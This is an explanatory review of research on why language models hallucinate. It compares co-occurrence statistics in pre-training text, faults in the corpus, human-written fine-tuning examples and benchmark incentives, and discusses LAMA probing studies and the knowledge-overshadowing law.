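# Sources of hallucination in language models: word co-occurrence, pre-training text and human-written benchmarks

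## What counts as a hallucination and how a language model acquires facts

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to words based on the words around them and writes by picking likely words one after another. The resulting text is usually fluent, but it is sometimes false or unsupported by the document the user supplied. Researchers call both failures hallucinations, and they disagree about the causes.

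A single wrong answer can have several possible causes. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Canada and the model answers Toronto instead of Ottawa. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, use this invented case to introduce their explanation, which is that the training text mentions Canada together with Toronto far more often than with Ottawa. But the error could also have other causes. Some sentences in the training text may be wrong. The people who wrote examples for a later round of training may have included unsupported answers. Or the model may never have learned the fact, and answered anyway because the tests that developers use give no credit for "I don't know".

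### Factual errors and unsupported statements

A factual error is a false statement about the world. An unsupported statement is one that the supplied source does not back, whether or not it is true. The two often coincide, but *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which they differ. A user supplies a document in which the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars, and asks where the games were held according to that document. The model answers Paris, which is true but unsupported, whereas Mars would have been false but supported.

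Statements in a summary that its source doesn't support can be true or false. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied programs that reduce a BBC article to a single sentence. One article was about Zac Goldsmith's candidacy for mayor of London and did not give the year of the election. A model's summary correctly gave the year as 2016, as did the human-written summary. Maynez and colleagues count that "2016" as a hallucination because a reader can neither find it in the article nor infer it. The model's summary also named a Conservative MP called Zac Goldwin, who does not exist.

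Maynez and colleagues had three annotators judge each of five summaries for 500 articles. They found hallucinations in more than 70% of single-sentence summaries, and sorted them into intrinsic ones, which misrepresent material in the article, and extrinsic ones, which add material from outside it. Over 90% of the extrinsic ones were false, so for these systems, counting unsupported additions comes fairly close to counting false ones. The ratio depends on the model, though, and summarisers that started from a pre-trained model had the highest share of true additions. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) notes that true additions could even improve summaries.

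In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace the term from machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence, through summarisation, to its present loose use for anything fluent and wrong. In their example, a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, but a model asked where Holmes lives replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher in summarisation might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher in open-domain question answering might not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues want every evaluation to specify what counts as true, how much of it the model can access, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. They argue that it is otherwise hard to tell what a 40% reduction in hallucinations measures.

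Other papers define hallucination differently. Bang and colleagues reserve the term for output inconsistent with the user's input or with the training data, and treat factual accuracy as a separate problem. By this definition, a model whose training text stops in September 2023 does not hallucinate when it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, even if the user asks after the Paris games have taken place. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) also compares output with the training data, and counts even a true statement as a hallucination if no training text supports it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use the term for plausible falsehoods. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, apply it to false, contradictory and ungrounded content alike, whereas *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) separates conflicts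 with world knowledge from failures of faithfulness. A review of fourteen bibliographic databases, cited in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), found no consistent usage.

What counts as a hallucination matters for measurement. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) ranks a range of scores that use a model's uncertainty to flag likely hallucinations by how well they work on four datasets. The datasets test faithfulness to a supplied text, short factual answers, the claims in long answers, and whether a model declines questions built on false premises. For the same model, the rankings barely agreed across datasets. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, averaged between 0.09 and 0.13. Rankings agreed more across models on the same dataset, with tau between 0.30 and 0.71. The study covers only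 three small models, but it is a good reason not to compare one model's hallucination rate on a summarisation test with another's on a quiz.

### How a model learns from text

In the first stage of training, called pre-training, a language model learns to predict words from a very large body of text, called a corpus. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023) puts the usual size of a corpus at the time between 5 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pre-training comes in two forms. In next-word prediction, the model receives text such as "The capital of Canada is" and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. In masked-word prediction, it receives a sentence with a word hidden anywhere in it and can use the text on both sides to fill the gap. Most current chat models use next-word prediction, while much early research on factual knowledge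 used masked-word models.

After each prediction the training procedure compares the model's probabilities with the word that actually stood in the text, and imposes a penalty:

penalty = −log p(actual word)

Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, solely to lower the penalty. Suppose a model gives Ottawa a probability of 0.6 and Toronto 0.2. If the sentence in the corpus ends in Ottawa, the penalty is about 0.51 (the negative natural logarithm of 0.6), and the adjustment raises the probability of Ottawa. If a web page wrongly ends the sentence in Toronto, the penalty is about 1.61, and the same procedure raises the probability of Toronto. With nine such sentences ending in Ottawa and one in Toronto, a model that gives Ottawa 0.9 and Toronto 0.1 has the lowest average penalty.

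Pre-training has no separate test for truth. A model learns facts indirectly, because most sentences about Canada's capital are correct and a model that predicts them well must favour Ottawa. The same problem arises when a model is given a source text. Maynez and colleagues point out that summarisers learn by raising the probability of the human-written summary word by word, which does not necessarily reward faithfulness to the article.

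The next stage is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples of the wanted behaviour. In its simplest form, people write good answers and the model learns to predict them, with the same kind of penalty as before. Many developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the model based on a prediction of which response people would prefer. This brings in human judgement, but the response people prefer may be false.

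To generate text, software picks each token using the model's probabilities. It may always take the most probable token, or it may draw tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, in which case the 0.9/0.1 model above outputs Toronto about one time in ten. Evaluation means scoring such answers on a fixed set of questions. Developers use the scores to decide what to train for next, but evaluation itself does not change the parameters.

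### Counting which words appear together

Co-occurrence is how often two words or names appear in the same stretch of text. Kang and Choi take the stretch to be a whole document, because counting within narrower windows across a corpus of 800 gigabytes would have cost too much computation. Raw counts favour words that are common everywhere, so researchers often correct for this with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

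PMI(subject, object) = log₂ [ P(subject, object) / (P(subject) × P(object)) ]

A PMI of zero means that the pair appears together exactly as often as chance predicts. The table below assumes a corpus of 100,000 documents, 1,000 of which mention Canada. All figures in the table are invented. The co-occurrence counts come from Kang and Choi's illustration, and the totals complete the arithmetic.

| Word | Documents with the word | Documents with the word and "Canada" | Share of "Canada" documents | PMI |
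|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto | 1,230 | 246 | 24.6% | 4.3 |
| Ottawa | 38 | 19 | 1.9% | 5.6 |
| London | 4,000 | 8 | 0.8% | −2.3 |

Toronto appears with Canada in far more documents than Ottawa does. Ottawa has the higher pointwise mutual information (PMI) with Canada, because half of the few documents that mention it also mention Canada, compared with a fifth of those that mention Toronto. However, PMI can overrate rare words. A word that occurs in only one document would score 6.6, higher than either city, if that document also mentioned Canada. Neither measure represents the relation "is the capital of", so a model that relied on either would be right only when the most strongly associated word happened to be the answer.

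### Testing facts by filling in blanks

Researchers commonly test which facts a model has learned by having it fill gaps in sentences. The best-known test of this kind is LAMA (Language Model Analysis), which was introduced in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) and built from existing collections of facts. Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as Dante, born in, Florence. A hand-written template for the relation turns it into "Dante was born in ___", and the model ranks about 21,000 candidate words for the gap. Petroni and colleagues count a fact as known if the model ranks the right word first. They accept only one-token answers and use one template per relation. They regard the score as a lower bound because a model that fails with the template sometimes gives the right answer when the sentence is worded differently.

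The largest section of LAMA, called T-REx, covers 41 relations from the database Wikidata. BERT-large, a masked-word model trained on English Wikipedia and a collection of books, ranked the right word first for 32.3% of the facts in this section. The figure was 74.5% for one-to-one relations such as "capital of" and 24.3% for many-to-many relations. A baseline that ranks words by how often they are the answer for a relation, without using the subject of the fact, scored 22.0%, about two-thirds of BERT-large's overall score.

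Petroni and colleagues themselves warned that BERT-large might merely have learned associations "from co-occurrence patterns" when it did better than a system built to extract facts from text on a smaller section about births and deaths. They also found that accuracy rose with the number of times the object, though not the subject, appeared in the training text. *CoLAKE* (2020) reports results on a later version of the test without the easily guessed items, where the smaller BERT model's score on T-REx fell from 32.5% to 23.3%. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) describes a variant that puts a misleading word in front of the sentence, as in "Talk? Birds can ___", to see whether it displaces an answer that the model had previously got right.

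LAMA measures factual errors. It cannot detect unsupported statements because it supplies no source, and it does not let a model decline to answer because some word always ranks first. When BERT-large had to complete "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___", it gave Rome and Florence the same probability to the precision that Petroni and colleagues report. Rome ranked first but Florence was correct, so the answer was scored as wrong, just as a confident mistake would be. Kang and Choi test next-word models on LAMA's T-REx section by cutting each sentence off just before the gap, and the same caution applies to their figures.

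### Four accounts of the error

According to the co-occurrence account, a model answers with the word that appeared most often with the subject in its training text, even when another word is correct. This bias arises in pre-training, and Kang and Choi report that neither using larger models nor fine-tuning removed it.

Other researchers blame the content of the pre-training text. Bang and colleagues list missing, contradictory and noisy information, and Lamba and colleagues add social and topical bias. On this view, even a model that learned the text perfectly would inherit its faults.

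Another explanation is that models learn to hallucinate from the human-written examples used in fine-tuning, because the people who write them often add things that the source does not support. Fine-tuning may also make the problem worse. *Improved Beam Search for Hallucination Mitigation in Abstractive Summarization* (2022) cites work by Dziri and colleagues in which dialogue models produced a larger share of unsupported responses than their training data contained.

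Kalai and colleagues argue on statistical grounds that a model trained on an error-free corpus would still be prone to errors, especially about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that appear in the corpus once or not at all. These errors originate in pre-training, and persist through later training because most evaluations reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

Work on human-written examples mostly explains unsupported statements, while the co-occurrence and statistical accounts mostly explain factual errors. The part of the statistical account that deals with rare facts does little to explain the Toronto answer, because Canada's capital is hardly a rare fact in English text. The co-occurrence account and the complaint about the corpus's content both attribute errors to pre-training, but they imply different results from cleaning the corpus. Under the co-occurrence account, the Toronto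 error could persist even if every sentence that wrongly calls Toronto the capital were deleted, because Toronto could still be the city that appears most often beside Canada.

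## Evidence that models answer with words that often appear together

In 2019, Petroni and colleagues suspected that BERT-large had learned associations rather than facts. This is hard to test because a model that answers by association and a model that has learned the relation will give the same answers to most questions. Three studies from 2022 and 2023 tried to distinguish between these possibilities, two in masked-word models and one in next-word models.

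### One question under different rules

Suppose a model has to complete "Marie Curie was born in ___" with Paris, Warsaw or London. The counts in the table are invented.

| City | Documents that mention both Curie and the city | Sentences that give it as her birthplace | Sentences that give it as her workplace | Sentences with "was born in" and the city, about anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 900 | 2 | 300 | 5,000 |
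| Warsaw | 350 | 120 | 1 | 600 |
| London | 200 | 0 | 0 | 9,000 |

A program that picks the city appearing most often with the subject answers Paris, which is wrong. A program that picks the city appearing most often with the words "was born in" answers London for every subject. A program arrives at Warsaw only if it counts the sentences that state where the subject was born.

For the sentence "Marie Curie worked in ___", raw co-occurrence still gives Paris, which is correct here. A correct answer is therefore no evidence that the model has learned where Curie worked. Testing for that knowledge requires questions where co-occurrence and the fact give different answers.

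### Masking words in Wikipedia sentences

Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *How Pre-trained Language Models Capture Factual Knowledge?*, looked at which words in a sentence a model uses to fill a gap. They tested BERT, RoBERTa, SpanBERT and ALBERT, all masked-word models from around 2019, on sentences from Wikipedia, which most such models had seen in pre-training. In one example the sentence gives Columbus's dates of birth and death and calls him an Italian explorer, and the gap is the date of death. Li and colleagues sort the remaining words by their relation to the missing ones:

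- Knowledge-dependent words name the subject and the relation, and so settle the answer for anyone with a database of facts. Here they are "Columbus" and "died".
- Positionally close words stand nearest to the gap. Here they are "died" and "was".
- Highly co-occurring words have the highest PMI with the missing words across Wikipedia. Here they are "Columbus" and "explorer".

The model first sees the sentence with only the date missing and ranks possible words for the gap. Its score is the reciprocal of the correct word's rank, so 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, and 0 for anything outside the top hundred. Li and colleagues then mask one group of words as well, and score the model again. If the correct word drops from first place to fourth, the loss is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The average loss over about 4.8 million samples is what they call the average treatment effect, a term from the statistics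 of experiments:

effect = average of (1/rank with the words visible − 1/rank with the words masked)

For comparison, they also masked randomly chosen words. Within a sentence, every group had the same number of words, on average 4 out of 23. The results for BERT-base were as follows.

| Words masked | Average treatment effect | Gaps filled correctly | Correlation with recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.2% | – |
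| Positionally close | 0.41 | 2.7% | −0.22 |
| Highly co-occurring | 0.18 | 19.7% | 0.00 |
| Knowledge-dependent | 0.16 | 22.1% | 0.15 |
| Random | 0.11 | 26.7% | −0.08 |

The last column comes from a second test. Li and colleagues took facts that the model had filled in correctly in the Wikipedia sentence and asked for them again in several short rewordings. They scored the model on both accuracy and consistency, and correlated this score with how much the model had depended on each group of words. The model tended to recall facts better when it had depended more on knowledge-dependent words, and worse when it had depended more on close words. They conclude from the two tests that the models capture facts "ineffectively", because the models depend most on the words that help least with recall.

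However, the figure for close words is poor evidence of a shortcut. With "died" and "was" masked, nothing in the sentence shows that the gap calls for a date, or where the missing phrase begins and ends. A person would struggle with the same sentence. Masking random words measures the effect of losing any four words, but most of those words are not next to the gap. A better control would have replaced the neighbouring words with others of the same grammatical kind. The groups also overlap. "Died" is a close word that also states the relation, and about a fifth of the knowledge-dependent words in the whole sample were also close words.

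The co-occurrence account is best tested by comparing dependence on co-occurring words with dependence on knowledge-dependent words. The difference is only 0.02 in BERT-base, but it is larger in SpanBERT-large, at 0.24 against 0.14. However, 44% of the knowledge-dependent words, including "Columbus", are also in the co-occurring group, so much of the test compares words with themselves. Dependence on co-occurring words also did little harm to recall. Across 17 versions of the models, the correlation between the two ranged from about 0 to 0.16. All the correlations are weak, and even the 0.15 for knowledge-dependent words accounts for only about 2% of the variation in recall.

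The effect of masking also varied widely between facts, which the averages don't show. In a sentence about Kimwenza, a community south of Kinshasa, the missing word was "Kinshasa". Masking the knowledge-dependent words lowered SpanBERT-large's score by 0.86, while masking the close or the co-occurring words did not lower it. The model also correctly answered "Kinshasa" in all three rewordings of the question about Congo's capital.

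Li and colleagues measured only how the rank of the right answer changed. Their experiment can show which words support a correct answer, but not what the model answered when it was wrong. Explaining an error like Toronto requires comparing the wrong answer with the counts in the training text.

### Estimating the effect of the training text without retraining

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, made that comparison. They tested three heuristics that a model might use instead of knowledge:

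- Exact match: the model completes a sentence that it saw word for word in training, and may fail when the wording changes.
- Pattern–object co-occurrence: it gives the answer that appears most often with the wording, whatever the subject. This is the rule that led to London above.
- Subject–object co-occurrence: it gives the answer that appears most often with the subject, whatever the wording. This is the rule that led to Paris.

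Elazar and colleagues used existing models to estimate how counts in the training corpus affect a model's answers. Testing this directly would mean changing the counts and retraining the model, which they considered highly impractical for large models and corpora.

The study begins with a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In the graph, facts about the world influence both which names appear together and which sentences people write. Those sentences make up the dataset, the dataset shapes the model, and the model and the prompt determine the prediction. Facts therefore affect both the co-occurrence counts and the model's answers. Paris often appears with France partly because it is the capital, and a model that has learned this fact will answer France for the same reason. A correlation between counts and answers cannot show whether the model relied on co-occurrence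 or on the fact.

A standard rule called the backdoor criterion identifies which variables in such a graph to hold constant. The effect of X on Y is then

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

where do(X) means setting X by intervention rather than merely observing it. For subject–object co-occurrence, X is whether an object is the one that appears most often with the subject, and Y is whether the model predicts that object. Z is the number of sentences in which the pair appears, sorted into five bands from "at most one" to "more than a thousand". The formula compares top objects with other objects inside each band, and then averages over the bands. To make the comparison fairer, Elazar and colleagues matched each top object with the runner-up for the same subject and sentence.

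One example is Apple's browser Safari, which appears with Apple in 269 sentences and with Google in 256. Both counts fall in the same band. The model completes "Safari is a product of ___" with Apple and "Safari was sold to ___" with Boeing. It therefore picks Apple, which appears with Safari more often, in one of the two prompts and Google in neither, so the effect on these two prompts alone would be 50 percentage points.

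Elazar and colleagues wrote 194 "anti-patterns" for 35 relations. An anti-pattern, such as "Safari was sold to ___", calls for the same type of answer as the original sentence but changes the meaning, so the original answer is probably wrong. A model that attends only to the subject will still give the original answer.

They applied the method to 32 masked-word models trained on English Wikipedia and a collection of books. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

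| Model | Exact match | Pattern–object | Subject–object |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 2.95 | 12.42 | 18.54 |
| BERT-large | 4.14 | 9.27 | 19.81 |
| MultiBERTs (average of 25) | 3.73 | 9.12 | 17.83 |
| ALBERT (range of four sizes) | 4.24 to 6.32 | 3.1 to 8.15 | 13.95 to 16.52 |
| RoBERTa-base (trained anew) | 5.39 | 16.62 | 5.83 |

The MultiBERTs are copies of BERT-base that differ only in their random starting values and the order of the training data. Their subject–object effects vary by a standard deviation of 0.58, so the result for BERT is not specific to one training run. In untrained models, the effect stayed within half a point of zero.

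RoBERTa is the exception. Elazar and colleagues trained their own version because the original training data was not public, and it followed the wording much more than the subject. They suggest this may be because RoBERTa, unlike the others, has no training task involving pairs of sentences, but they did not test the idea. *PretrainRL* (2026) gives the main role to the pattern–object heuristic, arguing that models tend to neglect the subject and fall back on the answer most common for the relation.

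The effects also differ greatly by relation. In the MultiBERTs, the subject–object effect was 57.7 points for a product's manufacturer, 57.6 for the country of which a city is the capital, and 50.8 for continents, but only 1.9 for place of birth and 0.01 for a person's occupation. Elazar and colleagues introduce their hypothesis with a model that gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because the two names often appear together, but they found almost no such effect for birthplace. They note that a small effect can have several explanations, including that the model learned the facts properly, or that it did not retain them and uses some other rule.

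### Next-word models and the Pile

Kang and Choi studied the question in next-word models in 2023. They used GPT-Neo in three sizes (125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), all released in 2021 as open counterparts of GPT-3. These models were trained on the Pile, a public corpus drawn from 22 sources, so Kang and Choi could count how often each subject appeared with each possible answer in the training text. They used 20,662 LAMA facts for fine-tuning and 8,856 for testing.

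Kang and Choi sorted the test facts by the share of documents mentioning the subject that also mention the correct answer. Accuracy fell as this share fell, in all four models and both before and after fine-tuning. Larger models did better overall before fine-tuning, but their accuracy still fell with the share. Kang and Choi found the same trend in GPT-3.5, with 175 billion parameters, and in two versions of ChatGPT, one based on GPT-4. For these models, they used the Pile as a stand-in for the training data, which OpenAI had not published.

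A model could be less accurate on rarely mentioned facts simply because it hasn't learned them, so Kang and Choi examined GPT-J's wrong answers. They call an error biased when the model's answer appears with the subject in more documents than the correct answer does. Asked where Tim Mitchell was born, GPT-J answered London, which appears with his name in 246 documents, instead of Detroit, which appears with it in 19. It gave Yutaka Abe's place of death as Tokyo (43 documents) instead of Kyoto (14), and the owner of Bell Labs as Google (5,167) instead of Nokia (1,744).

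| Share of the subject's documents that mention the correct answer (group average) | Biased errors as a share of all errors |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 72% | 15% |
| 37% | 42% |
| 18% | 56% |
| 9% | 70% |
| 5% | 78% |
| 2% | 85% |
| 1% | 95% |
| All facts | 38% |

Much of the rise from 0% to 95% would occur in any model. No wrong answer can have a higher count than a correct answer that appears in every document about the subject. But if the correct answer has the lowest count of fifty candidates, any wrong answer will have a higher count, even one chosen at random. Kang and Choi do not compare GPT-J's errors with random errors. The overall figure also means that in 62% of errors, the model chose a word that appeared with the subject no more often than the correct answer did.

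Their better evidence is how often the wrong answers themselves appeared in the subject's documents. Even in the group where the correct answer appeared in about 1% of those documents, GPT-J's wrong answers appeared in 26% on average. Words picked at random would rarely appear with the subject that often. But London and Tokyo are also common answers to questions about where people were born or died, so some of these errors could equally come from the pattern–object heuristic. The counts also don't show whether the model had learned the right answer and a more frequent one displaced it, as research on knowledge overshadowing proposes.

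Kang and Choi then tried to remove the bias. With ordinary fine-tuning on the LAMA facts, every model except the smallest memorised most of them. But the models still did worse on the facts that were rare in the Pile, even though they had been trained directly on those facts. For "debiased fine-tuning", Kang and Choi ranked the facts for each relation by how strongly the answer co-occurred with the subject, and removed the top 10%, 30% or 50%. As a control, they removed the same number of facts at random.

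On the original fine-tuning set, GPT-J recalled more of the rare facts and fewer of the frequent ones after debiased fine-tuning than after fine-tuning with facts removed at random. Removing more facts brought little further gain on rare facts and clear losses on frequent ones. On facts that were not in the fine-tuning set, the two methods gave about the same accuracy, whatever the co-occurrence count. The model had memorised some rare facts but had not learned to rely less on co-occurrence in general. This is limited evidence against the possibility of a cure, because fine-tuning on one person's birthplace cannot reveal another's. If GPT-J had never learned the unseen rare facts in pre-training, debiasing could not have helped it recall them.

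### Frequent pairs are usually true pairs

The main objection to the co-occurrence account is that words that often appear together usually reflect a true fact. People mention Paris with France partly because it is the capital, and the more documents mention both, the more sentences are likely to state that fact. A model that learned only from those sentences, and never relied on co-occurrence, would also do better on frequent pairs.

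Kang and Choi tested a baseline that picks the candidate that appears with the subject in the most documents. It recalled about 60% of the LAMA facts when it could choose only among answers to the same relation, and GPT-J did no better under the same restriction. Kang and Choi take this as a warning that co-occurrence may inflate models' scores. But because the candidate with the highest count is usually correct, a model could also choose it on most questions without using the counts.

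Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, found support for the objection in the internal workings of GPT-J and OLMo, a family of models with public training data. They looked for linear representations of relations. A relation has one if a single simple transformation turns the model's internal representation of any subject (say, France) into that of the right object (Paris). They tested each transformation by using it to edit the subject, so that the model would give another subject's answer. The success rate of these edits correlated at 0.82 with how often, on average, a relation's subjects and objects appeared together in the training data. In OLMo-7B, linear representations formed consistently once the pairs appeared together about a thousand times on average.

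Frequent co-occurrence therefore goes along with structure specific to the relation. A model that simply answered with the word that most often appears with the subject would not need this structure. Models can also sometimes recall facts whose terms rarely appear together. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average, yet OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time when given a few examples.

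Only Elazar and colleagues designed their study to meet this objection. The anti-patterns change the relation while the subject and its counts stay the same. Elazar and colleagues also ran their analysis on an imaginary model that always gives the correct answer. If the method mistook knowledge for a heuristic, this model should have shown a large subject–object effect, but its effect was 0.23 points, against 18.54 for BERT-base. Li and colleagues cannot meet the objection, because their co-occurring and knowledge-dependent words are so often the same. The accuracy trend that Kang and Choi report is what we would expect if the objection were correct. In their biased errors, the count did favor a wrong answer, but they have no baseline for how often this would happen by chance.

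I would still not treat 18.54 as a precise measure of shortcut-taking. The paper's sample rows are inconsistent in how they score a correct answer that is also the most frequent one. Apple counts as following the heuristic in "Safari is a product of ___", but France does not in the parallel sentence about Paris, and the result for the imaginary model depends on this choice. Some anti-patterns also do little more than add "not". A model that has learned which country Paris is the capital of, but overlooks the negation, will answer France to "Paris is not the capital of ___", and the method will attribute its answer to co-occurrence. The bands are also wide enough that a top object with 900 mentions can share one with a runner-up that has 110. Elazar and colleagues stress that their estimates assume no unmeasured common cause, which nobody can test from the data.

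*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) builds this idea into a formal model, in which counts from the corpus act as a prior, a starting expectation that can lead the language model to a shortcut. Researchers have also begun to run the retraining experiment that Elazar and colleagues thought impractical, at least on short stretches of pre-training. In *Rewriting History* (2025), Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues took early checkpoints of the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models and found facts that the model had just learned. They then went back to the previous checkpoint, replaced every document in the next batch that mentioned both the subject and the object of such a fact, and trained again.

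Accuracy on those facts fell but stayed 30.7 to 66.5 points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer for the relation. Replacing every document that mentioned either the subject or the object eliminated the learning, though this changed 17% to 44% of the batch. Moving documents with both names into an earlier batch made the model learn more of the facts sooner. Co-occurrence in the latest batch therefore helps a model learn a fact, but other factors also contribute. These may include earlier batches, which Nadkarni and colleagues did not change.

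These experiments concern how models come to give right answers, not wrong ones. They also don't answer the objection, because a document that mentions both Paris and France may state that Paris is the capital of France, and replacing the document removes that statement along with the co-occurrence. Separating the effects of the two would require adding documents that mention Canada and Toronto together without saying anything about capitals, and testing whether the model becomes more likely to name Toronto as the capital.

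## How a frequent association displaces a true one

In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) taught models invented facts through text that stated each fact directly or text that only implied it, then compared what the models could do with the facts.

### Word pairs and usable facts

Zhang, Li and Wu fine-tuned LLaMA 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Gemma (7 billion) on invented facts about twenty countries, their capitals, and the animal each capital is famous for. For example, the capital of Andoria is Copperton, which is famous for its lion.

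The "Narrative" text states each fact in ten different wordings, while the "Referencing" text only implies it. One passage assigns a colour to each of four cities, with green for Copperton, and ends with the statement that the capital of Andoria is green. Other passages are multiple-choice questions in which the answer is a letter. To predict "green", a model must have stored that Copperton is the capital and then find its colour in the passage. A tendency to write "Copperton" after "Andoria" does not help with that prediction.

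Two ratios test what a model has stored. The comparison ratio divides the probability of "Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is" by the probability of another city in the same place. The negation ratio divides the same probability of "Copperton" by its probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not". A model that has stored only that the words go together should have a high comparison ratio and a negation ratio near 1. Zhang, Li and Wu found this pattern after Narrative training, whereas both ratios were above 1 after Referencing training. A model can store a fact and still process "not" poorly, which was a problem for some of the anti-patterns that Elazar and colleagues used. But here the same pre-trained models handled "not" better after one kind of training than after the other, so a general weakness with negation cannot explain the difference.

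The models then answered questions about the facts. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

| Question | LLaMA 3 8B, Narrative | LLaMA 3 8B, Referencing | Gemma 7B, Narrative | Gemma 7B, Referencing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which animal is Copperton famous for? | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95.0 |
| The same, with four options | 58.2 | 98.8 | 53.1 | 98.8 |
| Which city is famous for its lion? | 52.5 | 97.5 | 49.9 | 92.5 |
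| Which of two cities' animals runs faster? | 65.0 | 84.0 | 55.0 | 68.0 |
| Which animal is Andoria's capital famous for? | 38.8 | 92.5 | 36.2 | 81.2 |

The last row is the best evidence because its question requires the model to combine two facts. On that question, LLaMA 3 70B did no better than the smaller models after Narrative training (35.0%) but reached 91.2% after Referencing training. The row with four options is weaker evidence because the Referencing templates include multiple-choice questions, and according to the paper's appendix, the score is meaningless for a model trained on them. Guessing would give 50% on the question about running speed, so Gemma's 68.0% is a modest result.

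The Referencing text also removes less co-occurrence than the paper's title implies. Every passage about Andoria's capital mentions Copperton, along with three wrong cities chosen at random from nineteen. Any one wrong city would appear in about one passage in six, so Copperton is still the city that appears most often with Andoria. It probably matters more that the model has to use the fact to predict some other word.

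Zhang, Li and Wu also looked for where the two kinds of knowledge are stored in the models, which are transformers and process text through a stack of layers. They undid the fine-tuning changes layer by layer and repeated the tests. After Narrative training, simple answers depended mainly on the middle layers, while multiple-choice answers depended on the lowest third. After Referencing training, both depended on the lowest third. They concluded that the middle layers hold word pairs and the lower layers hold usable facts.

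The division is not fixed, however. When the researchers let only the lowest third of the layers change, Narrative training still produced poor reasoning, probably because the model then stored the word pairs there. Their explanation is that a model learns word pairs faster than facts, and once the pairs have minimized the training loss, it has no incentive to learn the fact as well. They tested this by training LLaMA 3 8B on Narrative text, resetting the upper two-thirds of its layers, and training it again. Accuracy on the two-step question rose from 38.8% to 51.2%, still far below the 92.5% from Referencing text.

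The advantage was smaller for real facts. On MQuAKE-T, a collection of facts recently added to Wikipedia, LLaMA 3 8B correctly answered 74.6% of multi-step questions after Referencing training and 61.3% after training on ordinary statements. The study covers only fine-tuning, and a common fact may appear in many more contexts during pre-training. The study also doesn't explain wrong answers to simple questions. The models answered all of these correctly after Narrative training, when no other city was more strongly associated with the question than Copperton.

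### The law of knowledge overshadowing

*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies an error that can occur when two groups of true statements share many words but have different answers. In knowledge overshadowing, the model answers a question about the less popular group with the more popular group's answer. For example, a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea names Kim Jong Un, as if the word "singer" were missing. On this view, a model that names Toronto as the capital of Canada gives too little weight to "capital" and too much to "Canada".

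They relate the error rate to three quantities:

- Relative popularity, P = m/n, where m is the number of training statements in the popular group and n the number in the rarer group.
- Relative length, L, which is the length of the shared and distinguishing words together, divided by the length of the distinguishing words. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", six words are shared and "singer" is the distinguishing one, so L = (6 + 1)/1 = 7.
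- Model size, S, measured in parameters.

The error rate itself is relative:

R = p(popular answer | rarer question) / p(popular answer | popular question)

The denominator corrects for how well the model learned the popular statements. If the model gives the popular answer to 90% of the popular questions and 45% of the rarer ones, R is 50%. The law states that R rises in a straight line with the logarithm of each quantity while the other two stay constant:

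R(P) = α log(P/P_c)
R(L) = β log(L/L_c)
R(S) = γ log(S/S_c)

The constants α, β and γ set the slopes, and P_c, L_c and S_c are the points where each line reaches zero.

To control these quantities exactly, Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on artificial sentences made of randomly chosen tokens. They varied P from 2 to 100 and L from 1 to 100, and used models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters. R rose with P, L and model size, even though the sentences contained no false statements for a model to copy.

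As an invented example, suppose a developer finds that R is 20% when P is 5, and 40% when P is 25. A fivefold increase in P then adds 20 percentage points to R, so α = 0.20/ln 5 ≈ 0.124 and P_c = 1. For P = 100, the law predicts R = 0.124 × ln 100 ≈ 57%. If the model gives the popular answer to 90% of popular questions, it should give that same answer to about half of the rarer ones (0.57 × 0.90 ≈ 0.51). The line must flatten eventually, because these constants put R at 100% when P = 3,125 and above 100% when P is larger.

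The most surprising result is the increase with model size, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to compression. Larger models are better at extracting general patterns, and may merge a rare statement into a common one that resembles it. But all the models were trained on the same small dataset. The paper gives its size as 19.6 million tokens in the text and 1.96 million in a table, and even the larger figure is less than 1/200 of a 5-billion-token corpus. In practice, developers usually train larger models on more text, and Kang and Choi found that larger models recalled more facts before fine-tuning. The experiment shows that size alone does not prevent overshadowing, but it does not show that larger models make more factual errors overall.

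Zhang and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation, based on an upper limit they derive for a model's error on the popular statements. This limit falls as the popular statements become more numerous and their shared wording becomes longer. They infer that the model generalises the popular pattern too far. However, the derivation does not cover the rarer statements or produce the logarithmic relationship.

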